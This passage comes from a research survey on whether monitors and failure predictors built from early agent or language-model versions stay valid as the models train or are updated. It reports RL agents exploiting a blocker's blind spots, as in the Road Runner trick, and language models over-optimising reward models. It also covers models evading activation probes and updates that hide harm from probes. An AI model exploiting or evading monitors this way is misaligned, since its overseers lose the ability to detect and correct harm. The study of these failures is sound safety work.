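Replay was the best method for parking, where many old weaknesses evidently remained, but it found almost nothing for the humanoid. When Biagiola and Tonella trained new agents on easier versions of the tasks, replay found only one or two failures in every 100 starts, even though each agent had failed in training. So replay can work well or fail completely, depending on how thoroughly the agent has corrected its old mistakes, which a developer doesn't know in advance.

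### Testing the assumption

The method assumes that earlier agents fail in ways related to the final agent's failures. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the method is insufficient if the failures look nothing alike. Their search results support the assumption for two tasks. Biagiola and Tonella's results also support it, since the original method found significantly more failures than random testing in all three of their tasks. For the walking humanoid, however, the averages for the original method and random testing both round to one failure in 100 starts. Biagiola and Tonella attribute the low yield to the number of possible starts. A humanoid start consists of 47 continuous values, so random draws seldom include a very dangerous one for the predictor to pick. Their own search, which constructs dangerous starts instead of relying on random draws, found more failures, so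 the predictor had learned something useful.

*Rare event failure test case generation in Learning-Enabled-Controllers* (Vardhan and Sztipanovits, 2022) independently tested the method on a car that has to brake before an obstacle. In the simpler version, only the car's initial speed varied. Random testing took 10,738 episodes on average to find a crash, while testing with the predictor took 6. This improvement is less impressive than it sounds because the predictor may have had little more to learn than which speeds are dangerous. In the harder version, the road also had a slippery patch of varying size and position. Random testing then took 22,252 episodes on average, and testing with the predictor took 36.

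Despite these savings, Vardhan and Sztipanovits found that the predictor's quality varied widely depending on how training had gone. Agents didn't improve steadily, so failures from one stage could become useless for predicting those of the final agent. Limiting how much the agent could change at each update helped only slightly. They too discarded most of the training records, keeping those from the last 300 of 5,000 episodes in the simpler version and the last 5,000 of 15,000 in the harder one.

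The most direct test is to take the starts recorded in training and run the final agent from them again. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DreamTest*, did this for thousands of starts in the same three kinds of task that Biagiola and Tonella used. The outcome changed for 2% of the starts in parking, 8% for the humanoid and 10% in driving. These percentages make the old records look more accurate than they are, because most starts were successes both times. Combining the changes with the reported failure rates shows approximately what happened to each group:

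| Task | Old failures that failed again | Old successes that now failed |
|---|---|---|
| Parking | 40% | 0.5% |
| Humanoid | 41% | 4% |
| Driving | 62% | 6% |

In parking and for the humanoid, the final agent succeeded from more than half of the starts where an earlier version had failed. But it was much more likely to fail from those starts than from ones where an earlier version had succeeded: about ten times as likely for the humanoid and in driving, and roughly 90 times as likely in parking. The assumption therefore holds for relative risk, although a single earlier failure is a poor guide to what the final agent will do from the same start.

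Some of the changes in outcome are probably due to chance. Xu and colleagues ran each start only once, and a humanoid that barely keeps its balance may fall on one attempt and stay up on the next, even with no further training. The recorded agents failed in only 2.6% to 11.5% of episodes, so most of the data came from agents that were already fairly competent. Outcomes would presumably change more often for agents that had barely begun training.

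Xu and colleagues then checked how well several predictors, all trained on the old outcomes, ranked the new ones. For a simple network that takes only the starting situation, AUROC went from 0.65 on the old outcomes to 0.68 on the new ones in parking, stayed at 0.71 for the humanoid, and went from 0.70 to 0.69 in driving. The ranking was only moderately good, but it hardly changed. The failure rate in parking fell from 2.6% to 1.4%, so a predictor with the right average for the old outcomes would have overstated the final agent's risk by nearly a factor of two. In driving, the rate rose slightly, from 11.5% to 12.8%. As in the simplified case, relative danger carried over to the final agent even though the overall failure rate changed.

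Their own predictor is a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next. It learns from every step of the recorded episodes and also learns to imitate the agent's actions. From a new start, it simulates several episodes and scores how likely they are to end in failure. This raised the AUROC on the final agent's outcomes to between 0.80 and 0.83. Xu and colleagues use the score only for ranking. They deliberately showed the model extra failures during training, so its scores don't have to match real probabilities.

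Its ranking was weaker when the car's goal was a parking slot that was absent from the training records. Its AUROC was 0.63, and the simple network's was 0.43, which is worse than guessing.

### How early is too early?

All four studies that trained predictors on training records used agents well past the beginner stage, and Biagiola and Tonella measured how much of the record to discard. They tried nine cut-offs, from the first 5% of training to the first 80%, and chose the predictor whose warnings were most often correct. The chosen predictors left out the first 50% of training for parking, 30% for driving and 10% for the humanoid. They explain that a beginner acts almost at random and fails wherever it starts, so its failures do not show which starts are dangerous.

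In the product form, *g* is almost flat for a beginner. If the arm drops nine glasses in ten from every position on the table, recording more drops won't show that the edge is the difficult place. The most useful records come from a middle period, when the agent still fails often enough to supply examples but already succeeds from the easy starting positions.

Few failures may remain once early training is excluded. After Biagiola and Tonella made the tasks easier and dropped the first 30% of training, only 17 failures remained for parking and 13 for driving. They then trained the predictor on how close each episode came to failure, such as how far the car strayed from the centre of the track. In driving, searches guided by this predictor found 10 failures in 100 starts, compared with 3 when the predictor learned only from success and failure. For the humanoid, they found 12 instead of 3.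 Parking used episode length as the measure and showed no improvement, probably because a long episode may only mean that the car started far from its slot. Choosing a good measure of near misses therefore requires knowledge of the task.

### Less safe relatives of language models

Testers of reinforcement-learning agents still use training records. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025), for example, extends Biagiola and Tonella's search to look for failures that are varied as well as likely. Recent work on language models also uses a less reliable related model, but not an earlier checkpoint.

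*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates the probability that a model will give a harmful answer to a particular prompt. A different model, the proposal model, writes the answers, and a classifier judges whether each one is harmful. The method weights each harmful answer by the probability that the original model would write it, divided by the probability that the proposal model would. If the proposal model is 100 times as likely as the original to write a certain harmful answer, that answer counts as 1/100. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes a version in which researchers deliberately make the proposal model unsafe by altering its internal activations while it writes.

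The formula is the same as in the driving and humanoid tests, and it has the same weakness. The proposal model must be able to produce every harmful answer that the original could give. An important difference is that Uesato and colleagues always ran the agent they were testing, so every failure they counted was its own. Here the unsafe relative produces the answers, and the tester infers the original model's risk from probabilities. This works because a language model assigns an exact probability to any text, whereas a robot's camera and motors provide no such probability for a whole attempt at stacking glasses.

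*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) describes a method that samples only from the model under test. While the answers are still incomplete, it shifts computation towards those that seem to be heading for the rare event. A tester who uses this method doesn't have to assume that a weaker or less safe model fails in similar ways.

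## What happens when the controller keeps learning under an early monitor?

Uesato and colleagues used their failure predictor only for testing, so it had no influence on the agents it scored. But a blocker that runs during training changes which actions the controller gets to take, and so what the controller learns. Saunders and colleagues trained a blocker on an agent's first few hours of play, then kept using it to block actions while the same agent continued learning. This is very close to the ideal test of a frozen early monitor, although the controllers only played video games.

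### A blocker for three Atari games

In each game, a researcher oversaw a fresh agent for about 4.5 hours, as described earlier for Pong, with the game slowed down. Whenever the researcher blocked an action, they substituted a safe one, and the agent received a penalty instead of its usual reward. The classifier, a small image network, was trained on these decisions. Once it did well on examples held back from training, it took over from the researcher, and the game ran at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

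Nothing that happens in an Atari game is really a catastrophe, so the researchers made up a rule for each game:

| Game | Catastrophe | What happened to a blocked action |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle comes close to the bottom of the screen | The paddle moved up instead |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | The agent made the same move without firing |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on the first level | The agent had to choose again |

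A person can prevent each of these catastrophes at the last moment without being good at the game. Losing a point in Pong is different because the decisive mistake may come hundreds of frames earlier. Saunders and colleagues deliberately left out catastrophes of that kind, so their results don't show whether a blocker could learn to prevent them.

Missing a catastrophe was much worse than stopping a harmless action, so the researchers recommend starting with a very low threshold, which blocks far too much, and raising it until the agent can learn the game.

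In Space Invaders, the penalties interfered with data collection. Once the researcher blocked the agent from shooting the left barrier, it stayed to the left of that barrier, where it received no penalties. It rarely went under the other two barriers, so the recordings contained few examples of shooting them. The researchers estimated that collecting enough examples would take 70 hours. They solved the problem by starting some episodes in the centre or on the right.

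### Two successes

In Pong and Space Invaders, the agents caused no catastrophes and still learned to play well. Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each of the three games.

Saunders and colleagues also trained agents that received the penalty but could still carry out the catastrophic action. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than the highest total reward an agent could earn, so a catastrophe was never worth it. These agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents without oversight, but the rate did not appear to be heading for zero in any of the games.

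After the blocked Pong agent had mastered the game, it still attempted a catastrophe about 0.012 times per episode, or roughly once every 83 episodes. To find out why, the researchers switched off further learning, and the rate fell to 0.003. When they also made the agent always choose its most probable action, the rate fell to zero. Removing the randomness in its choices while it kept learning didn't help. The cause was therefore probably catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old lesson while learning new ones. An agent that rarely enters the forbidden zone gets little further training to stay out of it. Even after the agent had mastered Pong, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 30%, so it was not safe to remove the blocker.

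The Pong blocker also worked for agents with different network designs, for one with a different learning algorithm, and for the agent the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. It blocked every catastrophe, and all the agents could still master the game. This is good evidence that a monitor trained on one beginner can guard other controllers when the rule is as simple as the position of a paddle. The last of these agents was a harder test than the others, but the paper describes its special reward as part of its earlier training. So the test shows that the blocker could withstand many attempts to enter the zone, but not that it could withstand a long search for its mistakes by an agent rewarded for exploiting them.

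### The failure in Road Runner

Such a search happened by accident in the game Road Runner, where the player runs from a coyote and collects points. Reinforcement-learning agents often discover that dying at the right moment on the first level lets them repeat part of it, which earns more points than moving on to the harder second level. The blocker was meant to prevent all deaths on the first level, which would also have prevented this trick.

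With the first version of the blocker, deaths were rare early in training, apart from a few brief spikes. After 16 million frames, the death rate rose almost to that of an agent without oversight. Videos showed that the agent had found a new version of the trick. It waited for the coyote in a part of the screen that looked unlike the rest, and the blocker failed to detect the danger.

The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the labels of the 20,000 frames on which they had trained the blocker, and trained it again without making new recordings. The average death rate fell from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001. That was a fiftieth of the rate without oversight (0.005), but still 100 deaths per million frames.

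Saunders and colleagues attribute the difference between the games mainly to how varied the catastrophes were. Deaths in Road Runner can look very different, whereas entering the forbidden zone in Pong always looks much the same. Incentives probably mattered too, since the agents learned to benefit from the catastrophe only in Road Runner. Pong gives no points for entering the zone. In Space Invaders, a player can gain an advantage by shooting a slit through a barrier and firing from behind it, but the agents didn't appear to use this strategy.

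### How learning selects for the monitor's errors

A simple model shows how a rare error can become common. Suppose a controller early in training makes 1,000 attempts at a game. In 900 it plays normally, and in the other 100 it tries something that would kill it. The monitor, which never changes, blocks 95 of these and misses 5. Relative to normal play, each round of training halves the blocked behaviour, because being blocked brings a penalty, and increases the missed behaviour by half, because it earns extra points.

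| Rounds of training | Normal play | Deaths blocked | Deaths missed | Share of attempted deaths that the monitor blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9.5% | 0.5% | 95% |
| 5 | 95.7% | 0.3% | 4.0% | 7% |
| 10 | 75.7% | 0.01% | 24.3% | 0.03% |

The monitor still recognises every dangerous action it recognised at the start. Its detection rate falls because the controller has stopped taking those actions and more often takes ones the monitor misses. At every stage, it would still score 95% on data from the early controller, so accuracy on that data overstates how safe the monitor will keep the controller later. Alarms fall from 95 per 1,000 attempts to 3 while actual deaths rise eightfold, so developers who watched only the alarms would think the controller was becoming safer.

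In terms of the earlier bound for fixed rules, the missed deaths have become about 49 times as common. That bound is very pessimistic if the controller changes for reasons unrelated to the monitor, because the monitor would then miss the fastest-growing situations only by coincidence. But when undetected harm increases the controller's reward, learning makes the situations the monitor misses more common.

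The controller learns to exploit a monitor's error only if it encounters the error and gets more reward from it than from normal play. In Road Runner, encountering the error took millions of frames. If the deaths the monitor missed earned no more reward than normal play, their share in the example would be 0.55% after ten rounds, almost the same as at the start.

A long period without accidents is weak evidence of safety if the controller is still exploring. The Road Runner agent found its new trick only after playing about 800 times as many frames as the blocker's training set contained.

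### Watching, blocking and rewarding

The amount of selection depends on what the developers do with the monitor's output. If nobody acts on its scores, learning doesn't favour behaviour that the monitor misjudges, though the monitor can still become outdated as the controller improves. Developers can reintroduce selection without noticing, for example by saving 50 checkpoints and releasing the one with the fewest alarms. That checkpoint may be the safest, or it may be the one whose failures the monitor is worst at recognising.

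A monitor that blocks actions favours errors that increase task reward, even without a penalty. If the agent in the table received no penalty for a blocked death, blocked attempts would stay as common relative to normal play as they were at the start, and after ten rounds 22.5% of all attempts would still end in a missed death. In this model, the penalty mainly makes the alarms disappear.

A monitor can also supply the training signal. The penalty in the Atari experiments did this in a limited way, because it was all or nothing and an agent could avoid it equally well by playing normally or by going undetected. The pressure to exploit the monitor's errors is stronger if the controller receives the monitor's score as its reward. Any output that the monitor scores too highly then receives more reward, even if the underlying behaviour has no other benefit, so the controller can gain from these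 errors without a trick like the one in Road Runner.

### Reward models as monitors under pressure

Language-model developers have trained models against this kind of score for years. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a second network called the reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Developers then train the language model to get high scores from the reward model. A reward model measures quality instead of danger, but it often resembles a frozen early monitor, because it learns from the language model's outputs before this training starts and then keeps scoring them as the model changes.

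In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a language model is optimised too far against such a score. Human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to define the true score. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on its preference labels. They then optimised the language model against a small reward model and checked the results with the large one.

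They did this in two ways. One was ordinary reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-*n* sampling, in which the language model writes *n* answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. In both cases, the true score first rose and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising. Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the new distribution of answers has moved from the original one. The true score then followed

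best-of-*n*: *R* = *d* × (α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: *R* = *d* × (α − β ln *d*).

The constant α describes the initial gain, and β describes how strongly the reward model's errors reduce it later. For best-of-*n*, the true score peaks at *d* = α/(2β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the curve looks like this:

| Answers to choose from (*n*) | Distance *d* | True score |
|---|---|---|
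| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 148 | 2 | 1 |
| 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 4 | 0 |

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, then used it to correctly predict the results up to *n* = 60,000.

They distinguish two causes. The first is noise. Suppose that the reward model's score is the true score plus an independent random error, that both are normally distributed with an average of zero, and that their variances are *V* and *W*. Among answers with a reward-model score of *y*, the average true score is then

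*y* × *V*/(*V* + *W*).

If *V* and *W* are equal, half of any high score is luck. Choosing higher-scoring answers would still improve the true score, but more slowly than it appears to. So this kind of noise can't explain why the true score eventually falls.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers may have been better in that data, so the reward model gives them higher scores. Optimisation then produces answers so long that the extra length no longer helps. Similarly, a monitor that has learned to associate slow movement with safety could give a good score to an arm that lowers a glass very slowly but misses the table.

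Gao and colleagues found that a language model with 6 billion parameters overoptimised about as much as one with 1.2 billion, and its true score peaked at almost the same distance. A more capable controller therefore doesn't automatically find more errors in a fixed monitor. But they compared only two sizes, and they warn that their formulas may not hold for systems that can deliberately manipulate the score.

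### Later work on overoptimisation

The pattern also appears in some newer methods that have no separate reward model and train a language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula fits these methods well too, with GPT-4's judgements as the measure of true quality. Even without a frozen scoring network, the training data are limited, and the language model can learn accidental patterns from them.

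More data helps surprisingly little. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on the true improvement that *M* comparisons can support:

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{*K*, ln(1 + 2*pM*)}).

Here, σ is how much the true scores of different answers vary, *K* is how far the developers let the model move, measured by KL divergence, and *p* is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Raising *K* raises the limit until *K* exceeds the logarithm. After that, only more comparisons can raise it. Because the limit then grows with the square root of the logarithm, doubling the achievable gain means raising *M* to roughly the fourth power, for example from a thousand comparisons to a trillion.

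Aouad and colleagues tested this with reward models trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, again with a larger reward model as the judge. The best achievable true score rose with the square root of log *M*, which explained 95% to 99% of the variation. For the smallest reward models, log *M* fitted about equally well, so the exact form of the growth is less certain than its slowness. The proof assumes that the true scores of different answers are independent, and the experiments selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a language model. If the result carries over, collecting ten times as many early rollouts would only slightly increase how hard a controller can safely train against a frozen monitor.

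Developers can also replace the reward model during training. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same total distance into *k* rounds, with a new reward model for each, should add β*d* ln *k* to the true score. The second round would add 0.69β*d*, but the fourth would add only 0.29β*d*. They had not tested this prediction, which assumes that α and β stay the same in every round.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran the experiment with small language models. They collected preferences on the latest model's answers, trained a new reward model and optimised the language model against it in each of four rounds. Overoptimisation decreased from round to round, and keeping the data from all earlier rounds helped considerably. For most methods, the gains became small after three rounds, roughly in line with the formula, and some overoptimisation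 remained after the fourth.

Wolf and colleagues also found that restarting each round from the original language model was reliable, while models that continued from a later version often failed to recover from overoptimisation in the early rounds. A better monitor therefore may not repair a controller that has already learned to exploit a worse one.

Updating the monitor also creates a theoretical risk. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses agents that learn their reward function while acting on it. Such an agent can have a reason to steer the learning process towards a reward that is easy to earn. An updated monitor could have the same weakness if the controller can influence the labels, for example by hiding a broken glass from the camera used to label the outcome. Armstrong and colleagues propose that the learning process should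 depend only on facts about the world that the agent cannot influence.

### Training against frozen and updated probes

Reward models score finished text, but developers can also use an activation probe as the training signal, in the hope that a model will find it harder to make its activations look safe than its answers. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) compares frozen and updated probes. The researchers started with two language models that comply with most harmful requests, Mistral 7B and a version of Llama 3 8B from which they had removed the tendency to refuse. They trained the probes on 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers. In each of up to 50 training steps, the model wrote answers to new prompts, the probe scored its activations, and training pushed the scores towards "harmless". A second term in the training objective kept the model's answers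 to ordinary requests close to the original ones.

The frozen probe stayed the same throughout. The continuously updated probe trained a little further after every step, starting from its current weights. The retrained probe was trained from scratch after every step. Both kinds of update reused the original 1,500 labelled answers, so they needed no new labels. The researchers ran these answers through the current model to get fresh activations.

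The table shows another language model's ratings, from 0 to 1, of how harmful the answers to 40 new harmful requests were. The researchers used either a single linear probe or a set of 16 nonlinear probes that all had to classify an answer as harmless.

| Probe during training | Mistral, one probe | Mistral, 16 probes | Llama, one probe | Llama, 16 probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
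| Frozen | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Continuously updated | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Retrained | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.22 |

With frozen probes, the training loss fell to zero, but the models remained almost as harmful as before. The scores of harmful and harmless answers had fallen together until both were below the fixed threshold. As in the invented table of ten glass-stacking rollouts, the scores still ranked the cases correctly, but the threshold no longer separated them. This time, training caused the shift, and the result was missed harmful answers rather than false alarms.

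Updating prevented this because the probe changed along with the activations. A linear probe corresponds to a direction in activation space, and by the end of training the updated probes' directions had turned by up to about 90 degrees. Continuous updating and full retraining each did better in some of the four comparisons, so updating the probe at all seems to matter more than which method is used.

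This experiment follows individual models through a training run, as a test of an early monitor should. But the models could already write fluently at the start, and the run lasted only 50 steps. Longer training might still expose errors that the updates don't correct, and the researchers describe robustness to stronger optimisation as an open question.

Explicit refusals made up at most 1% of the answers from the models trained with continuously updated probes, so the lower scores also don't mean that the models learned to refuse. Instead, the models reinterpreted the request as something harmless, left important parts out of the instructions, or produced broken text, which was especially common for Mistral. The training signal penalised activations that looked harmful but gave no example of a good answer.

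Results for honesty were better in this respect. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B, a model that reasons before it answers, against updated probes for deception, then pressured it to contradict its own beliefs in 100 test cases. The share in which it stayed honest rose from 47% to between 63% and 75%, depending on the type of probe, and its answers remained coherent.

Some AI safety writers argue that developers should never train on signals from a model's internals, because the model might learn to hide what the signal measures, and the developers would then lose a way of checking it. To test this, the researchers fitted new linear probes to the trained models. For harmfulness, these reached an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 before training. Even the models trained against frozen probes still contained the information, though the old probes could no longer detect it.

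That is evidence against the strongest form of the objection, but the main test is easier than a working monitor's task. The new probes classified labelled answers from an existing dataset, not the trained model's own answers. A model could still represent the difference between harmful and harmless text while producing harmful answers that look unusual to the probe. The researchers also acknowledge that earlier studies of training against probes had mixed results, and that some models learned to evade the probe instead of behaving better.

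The improvement was also easy to undo. When the researchers trained the safer Llama models on 400 harmless conversations without a probe, the models became harmful again. The model trained with 16 continuously updated probes saw its score rise from 0.09 to 0.83. The score of the standard Llama 3 8B, which had learned to refuse through conventional safety training, rose only from 0.11 to 0.12. Probe training may have made a small change to a harmful model, which further training then overwrote, but the researchers haven't tested this explanation.

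## Does a probe fitted to an earlier language model still work on its successors?

In the probe experiments just described, training deliberately pushed the model's activations towards whatever the probe scored as harmless. Most changes to a language model alter its activations only as a side effect, as when developers teach it to follow instructions, adapt it to a customer's task or compress it to save memory.

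Several studies from 2026 fitted an activation probe to one version of a language model, froze the probe and applied it to a later version. Most of these probes classify a user's prompt as harmful or harmless. The correct label doesn't depend on which model receives the prompt, unlike the risk of the tilted glass, which fell as the arm improved. But the meaning of the activations that the probe takes as input does change between versions.

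### How further training moves the activations

A linear probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. If *x* is the list of activations, *w* the list of weights and *b* the constant, then

score = *w* · *x* + *b*.

The probe's weights define a direction, and the score measures how far the activations lie along it. Changes in the activations at right angles to that direction don't affect the score.

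A real model has thousands of activations in each layer, but this example uses two. Suppose the activations for harmless prompts are normally distributed around (0, 0) and those for harmful prompts around (3, 0), both with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The probe reads only the first coordinate and raises an alarm above 2.33, which 1% of the harmless prompts exceed. The table shows how the same probe and threshold perform after five possible changes.

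| Change to the activations | AUROC | False-positive rate | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 1% | 75% |
| All points move 5 units along the second coordinate | 0.98 | 1% | 75% |
| All points move 1 unit along the first coordinate | 0.98 | 9% | 95% |
| All coordinates shrink by half | 0.98 | almost 0% | 5% |
| All points rotate by 30° around (0, 0) | 0.97 | 1% | 61% |
| All points rotate by 90° around (0, 0) | 0.50 | 1% | 1% |

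A shift or a change of scale keeps the scores in the same order, so a new threshold repairs the monitor, as it did for the ten glass-stacking rollouts. But after a rotation of 30°, the centre of the harmful cloud is at (2.6, 1.5), and the probe measures only 2.6 of the 3 units that separate the clouds. A new threshold can't recover the rest, but a new probe along the new direction would work as well as the old one did before the rotation.

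After a rotation, the probe still measures a share of the separation equal to the cosine of the angle. This share falls slowly at first, to 0.87 at 30° and 0.82 at 35°, so a rotation that sounds large can reduce the measured separation only slightly. Real training mixes all these changes and can move harmful and harmless prompts differently. Using a probe as a training signal can also change the scale of the activations, since *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) found that it made them larger.

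### How well the ranking survives

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, fitted a probe to each of four base models with roughly 7 to 32 billion parameters. A base model has learned to continue text but not yet to behave like an assistant. The fitting used 450 prompts, in which the harmless requests deliberately contain alarming words, such as "kill" in a question about how to kill a Python process. Tsatsos then applied each probe, without adjustment, to two successors of its base model: the developer's chat model and a "distilled" reasoning model trained on reasoning written by the stronger model DeepSeek-R1.

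The direction from the average harmless prompt to the average harmful one had turned by 17° to 35°, but AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027, and by −0.015 to +0.053 on 2,474 prompts from other sources. On the distilled models, the probes would have kept 82% to 86% of the separation based on the angles alone, but they kept 88% to 98%. A probe's weights don't have to point exactly along the direction between the averages, so how far that direction turns is only a rough guide to how much separation is lost.

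The probes may have transferred partly because they respond to alarming words. On the second set of prompts, they flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless requests that sound harmful. For one of the models, a simple classifier that saw only the text came within 0.03 AUROC of the probe. A prompt's words stay the same when the model is updated, so a probe that partly detects alarming words should be more likely to keep working than one that detects something subtler.

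Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, found much larger losses. Duan froze probes for four properties of a prompt: whether it was harmful, whether the stakes were high, whether it contained personal information, and whether it was a request to refuse or only resembled one. The probes were placed at six depths in each of two small chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. Some updates compressed the model by storing its numbers with less precision. Others were LoRA fine-tunes, which leave the original weights alone and train a small set of additional ones. QLoRA does the same with a compressed model.

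| Update | Median change in AUROC | Tests with a drop of at least 0.05 | Tests ending below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43% | 14% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 54% | 14% |

The kind of monitor mattered almost as much as the kind of update. AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of the tests for personal information but in only 8% of the tests for refusal. One of the fine-tunes taught the models to rewrite text without personal information, so it probably changed the activations that the personal-information probe reads.

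The information usually survived the update. In 42 of the tests, Duan fitted new probes to the updated activations, and these probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. This fits the rotation in the example, where the two clouds remain as far apart as before but the old probe measures along the wrong direction.

Duan also ran a smaller set of 12 tests on activations recorded while the model was answering. AUROC fell by 0.082, compared with 0.030 for activations recorded at the prompt. With so few tests, the size of the difference is uncertain, but it matters for a safety monitor that is applied to a controller's actions rather than to the requests it receives.

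### When the ranking holds but the threshold fails

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured what happens to an unchanged alarm threshold, which neither of the studies above focused on. They ran 18 tests on 16 published model updates. In each test, they fitted a probe for harmful prompts to the older model and set the threshold so that 1% of harmless prompts would trigger an alarm. They then kept the probe and threshold fixed and ran the same prompts through the newer model.

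In the worst case, the move from the base version of Mistral-7B to its chat version, the probe's false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The probe also caught 79% of the harmful prompts instead of 40%, because scores had risen for both harmful and harmless prompts. AUROC fell only from 0.917 to 0.911, and it changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18 tests.

The next Mistral update, from one chat version to another, had the opposite effect. False alarms fell to about a twentieth of their earlier rate and detection fell from 74% to 37%, while AUROC only fell from 0.978 to 0.973. This failure is harder to notice than the first, because users would soon complain if a filter blocked 15% of harmless requests.

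The false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of nine tests that began with a base model. In nine other tests, mostly between successive chat models or stages of their training, it at least doubled in two and fell by more than half in one. The updates in the second group may have been gentler, but Shire and Kim also changed the data and the prompt format between the two groups, so they don't attribute the difference to the kind of update.

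They explain most of the damage with a simple formula. Let μ₀ and σ₀ be the average and the standard deviation of the harmless prompts' scores before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ the same quantities afterwards. Then each harmless prompt's new score is approximately

μ₁ + (old score − μ₀) × σ₁/σ₀.

For example, suppose the average score for harmless prompts rises from 0 to 0.5 and the standard deviation from 1 to 1.5. A harmless prompt that scored 1.5 now scores 0.5 + 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.75, which is above the threshold of 2.33. If the scores are normally distributed, the false-positive rate rises from 1% to 11%. The higher average alone would have raised it to 3%, and the wider spread alone to 6%.

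The formula came within a factor of 1.5 of the real change in the false-positive rate in 90% of 63 tests at various depths in the networks. Many of these changes were easy to match because the rate had barely moved. In the 22 tests where it had moved substantially, the formula came that close in 17, compared with only 9 when the calculation included a shift in the scores but no change in their spread. The formula needs scores from the updated model, so it can explain the damage only after the update.

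These results are compatible with those of Tsatsos, who judged the transferred probes by how well they ranked prompts, not by their false alarms at a fixed threshold. Shire and Kim point out that Tsatsos's probes, at their default threshold, flagged more of the harmless but alarming prompts on the distilled models.

Duan's results are harder to reconcile with the other two because in Duan's study the ranking itself often got worse. Some of the gap may come from the choice of layer. Shire and Kim's main results are for the layer where the probe worked best before the update, whereas Duan counted six layers equally. At other layers, Shire and Kim saw AUROC fall by as much as 0.106. But they also fine-tuned a Mistral model with LoRA, and their median drop was about 0.009, a quarter of Duan's. They consider the remaining difference unexplained, since the two studies used different models, data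 and tasks.

AUROC is therefore a poor test of whether an alarm still works after an update. In Shire and Kim's first group of tests, across all the layers they examined, a rule based on AUROC detected only 2% of the cases in which the false-positive rate had doubled or halved. Running stored harmless prompts through the new model and counting the alarms detected 94%. This method also gave false warnings in 11% of the undamaged cases, largely because 1,000 prompts should produce only ten alarms, and that number can easily be five or fifteen by chance.

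### Resetting the threshold

The simplest repair is to run those same harmless prompts through the new model and move the threshold until 1% of them score above it. With 1,000 stored prompts, this brought the false-positive rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target in all nine tests that began with a base model. The developer needs no new labels, only access to the new model's activations and a set of prompts already known to be harmless.

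Like the successful rollouts used to set thresholds, the stored prompts have to resemble what the monitor will receive. The reset also can't correct the ranking. For the Mistral base model, the probe caught 40% of harmful prompts before the update and 35% after the update and reset.

A few harmful prompts among the stored ones can raise the threshold so far that the probe misses most harmful prompts. For a target of 1%, the threshold sits close to the tenth-highest of 1,000 scores. If an attacker slips in ten harmful prompts that score above all the harmless ones, the threshold ends up above every harmless prompt. In Shire and Kim's tests, the probe then caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts. Resetting the threshold on live traffic has the same weakness even without an attacker, because nobody knows how many harmful requests the traffic contains.

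Harmless prompts also can't reveal a problem that affects only harmful ones. Shire and Kim trained updates that hid one category of harm from the probe while leaving other scores nearly unchanged. For one of three categories, this worked in three of five attempts without setting off either the AUROC check or a check on harmless prompts. A small secret set of labelled harmful prompts revealed the attack each time. However, Shire and Kim added this safeguard after seeing the attack, and the attack wasn't designed to evade it.

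### Realigning the activations

When the ranking has deteriorated, the developer can try to turn the new activations back into the old ones. This means running the same prompts through both versions of the model and fitting a matrix *A* that converts each new list of activations, *x*′, into an approximation of the old list. The original probe then computes

score = *w* · (*A* *x*′) + *b*.

In the two-dimensional example, *A* would be a rotation of 30° in the opposite direction. The prompts don't need labels, because the matrix only has to match the two models' activations on the same prompt. But the developer must have kept either the old model or its activations.

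Duan tested realignment 216 times, and it succeeded in all 111 tests where the probe needed a repair. The standard was lenient, since a repair only had to recover half of the lost AUROC or raise it above 0.70. The average results were better than that. The probes for personal information had lost 0.13 to 0.15, and realignment returned them to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates. The method failed, as it should, when Duan shuffled the recordings so that the pairs no longer matched.

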